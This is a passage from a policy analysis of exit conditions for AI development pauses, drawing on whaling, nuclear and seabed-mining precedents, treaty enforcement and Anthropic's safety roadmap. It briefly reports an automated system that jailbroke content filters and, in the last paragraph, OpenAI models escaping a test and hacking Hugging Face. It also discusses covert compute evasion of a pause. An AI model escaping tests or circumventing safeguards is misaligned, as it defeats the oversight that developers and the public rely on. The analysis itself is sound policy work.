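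California's ban has outlasted every challenge to it, so the record does not show that lobbying quickly defeats such a condition. But the ban survived partly because a committee could stop each bill early and because, for decades, few companies anywhere in the country wanted to build reactors. AI developers would probably have much more to gain from lobbying, and would feel the losses from a pause sooner.

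New Jersey had a similar problem but relaxed its condition. Its 1973 law tied new nuclear plants to a federal standard for waste disposal, which the governor's office called "an outdated standard that cannot be met". Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* reports that the state will now accept safe storage that complies with federal rules. The change replaced an aspirational condition with an achievable one. Nuclear waste disposal remained unsolved nationally, so the difference between the two states came from state politics rather than progress on waste.

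### AI companies' political spending

AI companies and their investors already have the means to run a large campaign. Leading the Future, a political fundraising network backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national framework for AI instead of separate state laws, and has campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both figures predate most of the 2026 midterm campaign, so they probably understate the two sides' eventual spending.

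This spending shows that the industry can lobby and that its members do not all want the same rules. No government has imposed an exit condition on these companies, so the spending cannot show how one would change their lobbying. The companies might stay divided during a pause, with some defending a condition that others attacked, or their differences might disappear once they were all losing money under the same ban.

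## Relocation and defection from a pause

A developer that can neither meet an exit condition nor get it changed may try to escape the pause by relocating or defecting. Relocation means moving a firm or its researchers to a country with laxer rules. Defection means that a party bound by the pause breaks it, openly or in secret, or withdraws from it. A government can use its police and courts against a company that defects from a national pause, but the consequences for a government that defects from a treaty depend on what other governments are willing to do.

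The exit condition affects both choices mainly through how long people expect the pause to last.

### Expected length and the decision to leave

Suppose a paused firm loses 10 units of profit a month. It could move abroad for 150 units, but would need a year to build a data centre before it earned anything. If it expects to meet the exit condition within a year, moving gains it nothing. If the pause lasts 27 months, the firm breaks even, because the 15 months of profit after the year of building cover the cost of moving. If it expects the pause to last twenty years, moving is worth more than 2,100 units, before any discount for delay.

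A year is a realistic estimate of how long relocation would take. Finke reports that the fastest planned build for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, and that the quickest completed so far took about four. Individual researchers can leave sooner. Someone who enjoys building frontier models might put up with a year of security work, but probably wouldn't give up the rest of a career, and would take a lot of knowledge abroad if they left.

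The length of a pause also matters to a party that cheats in secret. A hidden project that needs two years to produce a better model is useless if everyone resumes after one, but in a twenty-year pause the cheat could have the most advanced model for most of that time.

Even if the temptation to leave never grows, a longer pause has more chances to fail. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, about 90% of pauses would last two years and 36% would last twenty. If any one of three countries could end the pause by leaving, and each had a 5% chance of leaving each year, about 74% would last two years and 5% would last twenty.

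The risk that a pause breaks down would change over time. It might fall if inspectors got better at their work and companies found other business. Carlsmith expects it to rise over decades, because governments change, many actors could eventually build dangerous AI, and a ban on research into better algorithms is hard to verify.

### Two countries that might both prefer to wait

Carlsmith thinks it can be too pessimistic to describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of human extinction and otherwise leads the world. If its rival gets there first, the risk is 60% and the rival otherwise leads. If neither races, the eventual risk is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere in between.

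Whether the country should wait depends on how much it minds a world led by its rival. Say that it values its own leadership at 1, its rival's at 0.5, a shared order at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both race, assume that each has an even chance of winning. The country can then expect the following:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country waits** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
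| **Country races** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.35, the average of 0.50 and 0.20 |

If its rival waits, the country does best by waiting too, even without inspectors or penalties, but if its rival races, it does best by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, where both sides prefer to cooperate, but only if they trust each other to do so. On these numbers, the country should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 46% likely to wait. If it valued a rival-led world at only 0.2 and a shared order at 0.6, that threshold would rise to 84%.

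A long pause makes that confidence harder to sustain. If the rival has a 5% chance of leaving each year, the chance that it stays falls below 84% after a little over three years and below 46% after about fifteen. A country that strongly fears its rival might therefore accept a two-year pause but reject a ten-year one, even if it believes all of the pause supporters' claims about extinction. This calculation overstates the danger somewhat, because it treats the decision as final. A country that saw its rival leave could start racing too, losing only the head start.

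A vague condition also lowers each country's confidence that the other will keep to the pause. If the condition is that "alignment is solved", one country could announce a solution and resume, and the other would have no way to tell an honest judgement from an excuse. For the more fearful country, a fall in confidence from 90% to 80% is enough to make racing the better choice. A precise condition, even a very hard one, makes cheating easier to recognise.

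Mutual restraint can also fail because the exit condition is too easy to meet. Suppose the two countries may resume as soon as they have secured their data centres, when the risk of extinction is still 40%. Waiting is then worth only 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 to the first country, so it would race even if it fully trusted its rival. With these values, waiting is worthwhile only if the pause brings the risk below a third. Supporters of an aspirational condition could fairly argue that it gives the countries a better reason to cooperate, provided the countries believe the pause will last long enough for the condition to be met.

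Carlsmith stresses that a government may not see the situation this way. One that thinks AI is harmless has no reason to give up the advantage of going first, and might not even want an agreement for everybody to slow down. Such a government would need incentives or threats to join a pause and to stay in it.

### Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement

Governments comply with many international agreements despite little enforcement. In the 1990s, some scholars took this as evidence that governments generally mean to comply, and that most violations come from unclear wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. Critics answered that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compared the argument to praising school orchestras for making few mistakes despite rehearsing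 less, without checking whether they have switched to easier music.

They define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each gains by cheating on an agreement to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut holds if a country that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

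The historical record fits this fairly well. The SALT II arms treaty let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. When countries agreed on much freer trade in the Uruguay Round, they also made retaliation against violators almost automatic. The ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s had weak enforcement and many violations. The United States, for example, converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000. The clearest exceptions are the deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War, which had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt these cuts were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing.

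A pause on frontier AI would force a large change on companies from its first day, since they would otherwise be training new models. Waiting for an alignment solution would extend that change from a year or two to perhaps decades. If larger and longer changes are harder to enforce, a government that chooses an aspirational condition should also plan for much stronger enforcement than it would need for an achievable one.

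The model's penalty does not transfer well to AI. A country can respond to a broken tariff agreement by raising its own tariffs, but if it responds to a broken AI pause by racing, it adds to the danger that the pause was meant to prevent. The penalty may also come too late to matter. Carlsmith therefore considers harsher measures, such as cyberattacks or military strikes on forbidden projects, and an agreement to build approved data centres where the other side could destroy them. These measures could make a treaty more credible, but they could also start a war.

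Downs and colleagues concede that their argument would lose its force if most agreements involved problems of coordination rather than temptations to cheat. Two countries in the position shown in the table need reassurance more than punishment. The argument applies better to a government that dismisses the danger, and to a company that would keep the profits from a new model while everyone else shared the risk.

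### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The commission's *The 'moratorium'* mentions two of the reasons: scientists lacked the information to set safe limits, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Research could resolve only the first problem. The commission also promised a full assessment of whale stocks by 1990, after which it would consider setting other limits.

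The commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches, and the commission endorsed it in 1994. Animal People's *Whales for missiles*, written that year, said the commission was perhaps less than a year away from ending the moratorium.

But governments had also agreed that they needed an inspection scheme before whaling could resume. They argued for years over international observers, ship tracking, DNA records of the whales killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the commission's chairman proposed a package that would have limited commercial whaling to national waters for perhaps the first five years. Some governments rejected any link between agreeing on the package and lifting the ban. In 2005 Japan proposed a version that would have lifted the ban. It needed three-quarters of the votes and got 23, with 29 against.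 By 2006 the talks were at an impasse.

Finke warns that some parties will prolong a pause after the original problem has been solved. The whaling ban is therefore a better test of this warning than California's nuclear ban. The scientists had solved their part of the problem, at least for the most plentiful stocks, but governments that opposed whaling on principle could still block its return, and they could point to inspection as a legitimate unsolved problem.

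Three countries continued whaling, each by a different route:

- **Norway** lodged an objection, which under the commission's rules meant that the ban did not bind it. According to Statista's *whaling no end in sight*, it stopped for a time under threat of American sanctions on its seafood. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and sets its own limits.
- **Iceland** did not object in time, but left the commission in 1992. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018) recounts that it rejoined in 2002 with a retroactive objection. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018) dates its commercial quotas under that disputed reservation to 2006.
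- **Japan** objected too, then withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It carried on whaling under permits for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme in 2014, but, as Infoplease's *whaling* notes, Japan returned the next year with a new research plan. In 2019 it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

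Japan (2020) attributed its departure to decades of failed negotiations and some members' "absolute position of zero tolerance to whaling". It promised to keep calculating its catches with the Revised Management Procedure, the scientific part of the exit condition, even though it was leaving the body that had endorsed the procedure.

Only Japan's exit clearly supports the idea that an endless pause drives parties out. Norway had objected from the start, and Iceland left two years before the commission endorsed the method. American pressure changed Norway's and Japan's behaviour, as Downs and colleagues would expect, but each found another way to keep killing whales.

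The ban still did much of what its supporters wanted. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by the three countries between 1986 and August 2024, roughly 1,150 a year. Japan alone had killed 5,519 in the 1985/86 season. The agency, which campaigns against whaling, credits the moratorium with saving several species from extinction. Whale populations can recover even if a few countries keep hunting, but a single country that leaves an AI pause might build the system the others were trying to prevent.

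The moratorium on commercial whaling has now lasted forty years. Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a path back to commercial whaling at a meeting in Hobart that ended on 2 October 2026, but the resolution never came to a vote (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Defection can also be reversed. Iceland may return to full compliance, as its government plans to introduce a permanent ban in February 2027 (Williams, 2026, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*).

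### Seabed mining

The dispute over deep-sea mining is closer to a case of relocation. The International Seabed Authority, which oversees mining in international waters, has issued 31 contracts to explore the seabed, but its members have never agreed on rules for commercial extraction. More than 40 governments want a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Mining companies therefore face a delay with no end date, although the Authority has not adopted a formal ban with an exit condition.

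In 2025 a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, asked the United States for approval to mine in international waters. The United States is not a member of the International Seabed Authority and has its own seabed mining law, so the company could seek a permit there without changing where it planned to mine. The Trump administration was keen to speed up such permits.

The Authority's members made little progress in the meantime. Its council put off the mining rules again in July 2026, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports. The annual assembly of its 172 members then ended without agreement on the rules, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Staaten einigen sich nicht auf Regeln* (2026). Two contractors have also taken the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage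 of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the chamber's first contentious case.

The American route has moved faster but has not yet led to mining. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, certified an exploration application from the company's American subsidiary. On 30 September, Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a court challenge to the certification, on the grounds that NOAA had withheld documents from the public. On 9 November, the company said it expected NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

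In June a second company, Deep Sea Minerals, cleared an early step in the same process (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). The Authority's remaining members now have to consider whether to finish their rules sooner or risk companies mining without them. An AI company that found a country willing to host it during a pause could put similar pressure on the governments it had left.

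The delay probably wasn't the only cause. The Authority's rules had been overdue for years before the company applied to the United States, and it applied when an American government was offering help. To escape a pause, a firm needs a reason to leave and a country that will take it. Even with both, a company that began this process in 2025 was still waiting for its permits in November 2026.

### Chips and data centres

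AI companies may find relocation harder than mining companies do. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI depends on specialised chips from a supply chain with very few firms at key points, such as ASML, which makes the machines for producing advanced chips, and TSMC, which makes the chips. These chips run in large data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. If the countries that control the supply chain joined a pause, they could refuse to send chips to a company that moved abroad. They could also watch for unusual construction or power use in countries whose governments claimed to be complying.

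These controls are more convincing for a short pause than for a long one, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, an outlaw project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain. If the halving time is between five and 14 months, the project with a tenth of the computing power would need between 17 months and nearly four years.

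Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, when fewer people could run large experiments, or faster if AI systems did the research. Governments could offset these improvements by lowering the limit on computing power over time. But if the computing power needed halved every eight months, as estimated, the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have to fall to about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> within five years. A few dozen modern chips could complete a training run of that size in about a week, and they would be much harder for inspectors to find than a large data centre.

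Carlsmith therefore thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding a pause for at least a few years, but he considers research on algorithms a serious, perhaps fatal, problem for a pause of several decades. He is more hopeful about enforcement within a country, since governments already forbid some kinds of dangerous research. Stopping secret research on algorithms everywhere would take a level of surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

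### What the exit condition cannot change

Supporters of a demanding condition can reply that every strict pause faces these problems. On the first day, a government that rejects the idea of a pause has the same reason to stay out whether the condition is better security or solved alignment. A company that wants to cheat needs the same chips in either case. A member might also claim that circumstances have fundamentally changed, and Finke thinks a likely ground would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A well-chosen exit condition cannot prevent that, though a shorter pause gives the outsider less time to catch up.

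Finke adds that a government is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own decisions, particularly because its view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. A withdrawal clause can reduce this risk, as can an exit condition that the government expects its developers to meet, because it then expects to be able to resume development without breaking the treaty.

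Finke warns that developers who are confident that limits will expire on a known date can spend the remaining time preparing to expand. They might buy land, arrange power supplies and stockpile chips, which would also help them if they decided to leave the pause early. An achievable condition would encourage the same preparations once developers were close to meeting it.

The process for approving a developer's return to work could also help those who cheat on the pause. Carlsmith notes that a country may have to reveal sensitive details of its methods to show an international body that its next model is safe. If some of that body's staff secretly work for a rival, the details could end up in a hidden project and make it more capable. A pause with a series of achievable conditions would require many such reviews, while one that lasted until alignment was solved might require only a few. Leaving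 out the approval process would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith thinks countries would then be less likely to agree to a pause.

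## Features of a condition that change its incentives

Two exit conditions can require the same work and still lead developers to behave differently. Suppose a security standard would cost a company 200 units and take a year to meet, and each month of a pause costs the company 10 units. If the pause lasts until the company meets the standard, the company has good reason to do the work. If the pause ends after two years regardless, the work would end it only 12 months sooner and save 120 units, so the company is better off waiting.

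Five features of a condition can change behaviour without making the condition easier or harder to meet: what happens when nobody meets it, who judges it, who may amend it, whether developers resume separately or together, and whether failure brings legal penalties or only embarrassment.

### If nobody meets the condition

If the lapse came after five years instead of two, the same security work would save 48 months, or 480 units, and the company would do it. But a research programme that needed four and a half years would save only six months, and one that needed six years would save nothing. An expiry date therefore discourages work on an aspirational condition more than work on an achievable one.

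The default also gives a veto to whichever side prefers it. Suppose several countries have to agree on the terms for resuming. If the pause lapses without an agreement, a country that wants to resume soon can get its way by rejecting every proposal, and a country that wants to wait can do the same if the pause continues by default. The whaling moratorium continues by default, so its defenders have only had to stop others from reaching the three-quarters majority needed to end it.

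New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, lapsed by default after ten years unless the parties renewed it, which they could do for no more than five. They renewed it a month before it expired, but Russia later suspended its participation and the treaty has now ended. Negotiators could weaken each side's veto by having the limits loosen one step when the term ends, because neither side could then get everything it wanted by refusing to agree.

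### Who judges it

Suppose the evidence suggests a 90% chance that a developer's safeguards are good enough. A judge who would lose 10 units by wrongly blocking the developer and 50 by wrongly approving it expects to lose 9 by refusing and 5 by approving, so she approves. If she would instead lose 200 units by wrongly approving, she expects to lose 20 by approving, so she refuses. The larger loss raises the confidence she needs to approve from about 83% to about 95%.

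A company's chief executive, who loses out from delay, tends to be a more lenient judge of whether the condition has been met than an official who would be blamed for a disaster. A developer therefore has to produce better evidence for the official, even if the condition's wording is the same.

In version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic accepts that outside bodies should ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, which is why Mowshowitz complained that the company promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. This is a sensible check against using rivals as an excuse, but executives can avoid the extra approval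 by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms.

### Who may amend it

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, key definitions are hard to amend, but developers can easily change their own safety commitments. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the state's Attorney General revise the definitions. Under the final law, only the legislature can do that, on the advice of the Department of Technology. The law also requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, which they can later rewrite. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company can discard a commitment just by publishing an updated policy.

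A company therefore has to persuade a majority of legislators to narrow a definition, but it can drop a safety test just by issuing a new document. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, adds that California and the EU both accept the revised text on its own. Outsiders have to compare the versions themselves to find out whether a promise has become weaker.

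Making a condition hard to amend protects it from lobbying but can also preserve a bad test, such as one that models have learned to recognise. A legislature could keep the power to relax the test but let an agency tighten it. Developers might then hide how easily they could pass, since an impressive result would invite a harder test.

### Resuming separately or together

Suppose three firms could meet a condition after 12, 18 and 36 months. "Collective exit" could mean that everyone resumes once any firm has met it, or only once every firm has.

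| Rule | Resumption | What firms have reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm resumes when it passes | After 12, 18 and 36 months | Race to pass, and keep useful safeguards secret |
| All resume once any firm passes | After 12 months | Leave the work to the fastest firm |
| All resume once every firm passes | After 36 months | Help the slowest firm, or try to have it excluded |

Letting development resume once any one firm is ready leads to the free riding described earlier, but requiring every firm to be ready gives the slowest one bargaining power. If each month of delay costs the fastest firm 10 units, it would pay up to 180 units to help the slowest firm become ready 18 months sooner, when the middle firm is also ready. The slowest firm could accept that help or hold out for more.

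Individual exit avoids both problems but gives firms a reason not to share their methods. The fastest firm would have the market for new models to itself for six months, and publishing its methods would shorten that lead. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive, but it can do so only if it learns about the safeguard.

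### Finke's proposed agreement

Finke combines several of these features in a proposal for a treaty between the NATO countries and China. The treaty would cap the computing power used to train a model. Models could still improve through better data and algorithms, so the cap would slow development without stopping it. Finke assumes that no member could shut down another's chips, so members would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

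Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None names criteria for ending the whole treaty, and most only set out how a single country can leave. Several arms treaties allow withdrawal over "extraordinary events" that threaten a country's supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still don't recognise its departure. Governments that wanted an AI treaty to end when developers met a safety condition would therefore have little precedent to follow.

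Finke judges possible conditions by four qualities, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** the condition reflects whether the danger has really passed, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** governments keep enough control over their own decisions to stay in the agreement.
- **Verifiability:** members can tell, from evidence they all trust, when developers have met the condition.
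- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
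| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The ratings are one author's judgement, and some are debatable. The absence of incidents gets a medium score for accuracy, although Finke warns that an incident-free period under restrictions may be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

Only "progress in preparedness" scores high on accuracy. It covers alignment research, protection against misuse, and society's ability to cope with shocks such as mass unemployment. Members could ask for approval by a council of experts, solutions to a fixed list of research problems, proofs that a system cannot produce harmful output, or a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain. They could also require every government to submit a contingency plan in a set format, though governments could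 easily satisfy this by box-ticking. Finke doesn't recommend any of these in particular, or think any one of them would be enough.

The treaty would limit training immediately and set the exit conditions later. A new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the members would have five years to agree on them. If they failed, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

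Finke models the proposal on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study the ozone layer and added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke puts the binding limits before the study because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion. Requiring the members' consent is meant to stop the organisation from imposing conditions that are too lax or too strict.

#### How parties might respond

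Setting the conditions later would give experts time to see how the limits affected safety research, but developers would have no definite target in the early years. A company might still work on security, since any sensible condition would probably include it. It would also have five years to persuade the organisation to adopt whatever it already did well as a condition.

Letting the treaty end if members cannot agree would favour governments that want to resume, because any one of them could raise objections until the five years were up and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that the consent of some members might be enough, which would weaken this veto. The proposal still falls back on a fixed time limit, which Finke rates low on accuracy, the most important of the four qualities.

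A known end date would also encourage the stockpiling described earlier. A company that expected the talks to fail could start a 12-month data centre project in the fourth year and have it ready when the treaty expired. Algorithms would have improved in the meantime. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, the same chips would achieve about 180 times as much after five years, or about 13 times as much if the limits cut that pace in half. Developers could then make a sudden leap when the limits ended. Finke accepts that the treaty might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. A two-year extension would delay the leap but also give companies a new date to prepare for.

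Finke chose four months' notice for withdrawal because that is how long the fastest large AI data centre took to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. This is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Members worried about a sudden departure would have reason to keep spare chips and power ready, which would also make it easier for them to leave. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

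### Embarrassment and legal penalties

During a pause, the main consequence of failing to meet an exit condition is that the pause continues. Fines matter mostly for developers that resume without permission or lie about their results. Before a pause, a government can penalize developers for missing a safety target, and the penalty's effect depends on who writes the target.

Suppose a company thinks it has a 60% chance of meeting a target. Publishing the target would bring a benefit of 3 units, perhaps by getting its departments to cooperate, and missing it would bring a loss of 2 units through embarrassment. The expected loss is 0.8 units, which is less than the benefit, so the company publishes the target. If the law adds a penalty of 10 units for missing it, the expected loss rises to 4.8 units and the company does not publish it. It would still publish a target it was 95% sure of meeting,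 because the expected loss would be 0.6 units.

Penalties can make a company's own promises more reliable but less ambitious, because the company can leave out targets it might miss. If a regulator sets the target, the company cannot leave it out, and a bigger penalty gives it more reason to meet it.

### Anthropic's roadmap so far

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a test of setting targets when the only penalty for missing them is embarrassment. The company introduced it in February 2026, in the rewrite that removed its general promise to pause. It describes the goals as "not hard commitments", but it must report missed goals in its Risk Reports and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records how the former goals turned out.

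| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
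| Find jailbreaks better than the prize programme does | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Analyse what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |

The last two goals grew out of the security projects Anthropic started in the spring. The company counts four of its eight original goals as met and has retired one. The other three, due in 2027, are automated investigations of attacks, central records of AI development, and a broad improvement in security.

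The jailbreak goal is the best evidence that the roadmap can accompany difficult work. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success and called it a research problem, but finished almost three months early. Its automated system attacked three generations of filters with the same eight questions used in the prize programme. It matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of filter and question, taking one or two days for each, while the prize programme took weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the comparison covered only biological weapons, although the goal had also mentioned chemical ones. But Anthropic had specified in advance what the system had to beat, which left less room to interpret the result generously.

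Other goals were much easier. Anthropic was "highly confident" it could choose some projects and write an internal report. After finishing the report on customer data, the company decided against a follow-up goal because it thought other internal processes would create enough pressure. If that was right, at least some safety work at Anthropic gets done without a public target.

#### A moved deadline and a retired goal

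Anthropic postponed the analysis of an extremely secure environment ten days before it was due so that staff could first work on broad security improvements, which it expected to do more good. Karnofsky feared that the ASL-3 effort had crowded out small, unglamorous fixes of this kind. A legal deadline might have kept the staff on the less useful job. But outsiders have only the company's word that it moved the deadline for a good reason. The finished work also gave little attention to physical security, which the original goal had included.

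The alignment goal fared worst. In July, Anthropic narrowed the events that would require it to update the public constitution. In October, 18 days after the target date, it retired the goal while considering which alignment goals would be most useful. It had done much of the work, including publishing the constitution and using interpretability in its assessments. But it admitted testing its alignment arguments less thoroughly than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because those checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed.

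Anthropic's October roadmap had dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment (Anthropic, 2026). Stopping a useless check may be good management, and the company plans to publish more about its thinking. Still, a company that finds it hard to choose even a modest alignment goal for itself would struggle to define "alignment is solved".

Mowshowitz saw nothing on the original roadmap that seemed likely to bind Anthropic in any important way. The record so far fits that view, since the company has mostly done things it already wanted to do and changed the goals that no longer suited it. Williams and Freund suggested a firmer commitment to minimum staffing or spending on the goals. Outsiders could check this more easily than research progress, and Anthropic could promise it without knowing whether the research would succeed.

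### Laws that enforce a developer's own promises

SB 53 gives some legal force to promises that developers write themselves. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that a large developer must describe in a framework how it "approaches" catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The state can fine the developer for violating that framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

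Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger rules, argues that a company could comply with SB 53 while openly doing almost nothing about these risks. The law sets no minimum standard and provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General suspecting a violation.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 partly fits the prediction that penalties make promises more modest. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary and could go further than the law required. Keeping two documents lets a company put the promises it is sure it can keep in one and its ambitions in the other. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

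Anthropic wanted its policy to focus on the risks it considered most important, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently, so a wish to avoid fines is not the only explanation. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which the February rewrite removed from the voluntary policy, according to Williams and Freund. So the law may have led Anthropic to keep describing risks that it would otherwise have left out.

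Developers made modest promises even without the threat of fines. Stelling and colleagues found vague wording and low scores across the industry in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. If the same companies score below that baseline in a few years, that would be better evidence that legal force weakens promises.

Anthropic supported SB 53 for the opposite reason, arguing that without it competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes. It later added that the law would prevent companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Disclosure still allows a company to abandon a commitment, but the company has to do so in public.

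#### New York and the European Union

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed in 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A developer could not have met that standard just by keeping a modest promise. But AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that New York, California and Illinois enacted as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. To the extent that New York's law relies on developers' own frameworks, it gives them a reason to be cautious about what they promise.

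The EU's code of practice sets a higher standard. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must send the EU's AI Office each update to their frameworks. They also commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice" (METR, 2025). A developer could keep a modest promise and still fall short of the code. When one company adopts a better safeguard, regulators can ask the others why they haven't. The companies would then share an interest in keeping best practice low, but each would also gain from looking safer than its rivals. The effect depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "state-of-the-art", since every developer will want to argue that its own framework qualifies.

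Developers sometimes ask for stricter rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026, after its models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. The incident had embarrassed the company, so it may have made the request partly to repair its reputation. But a stricter law would also bind its competitors, so it would disadvantage OpenAI less than a stricter promise of its own.
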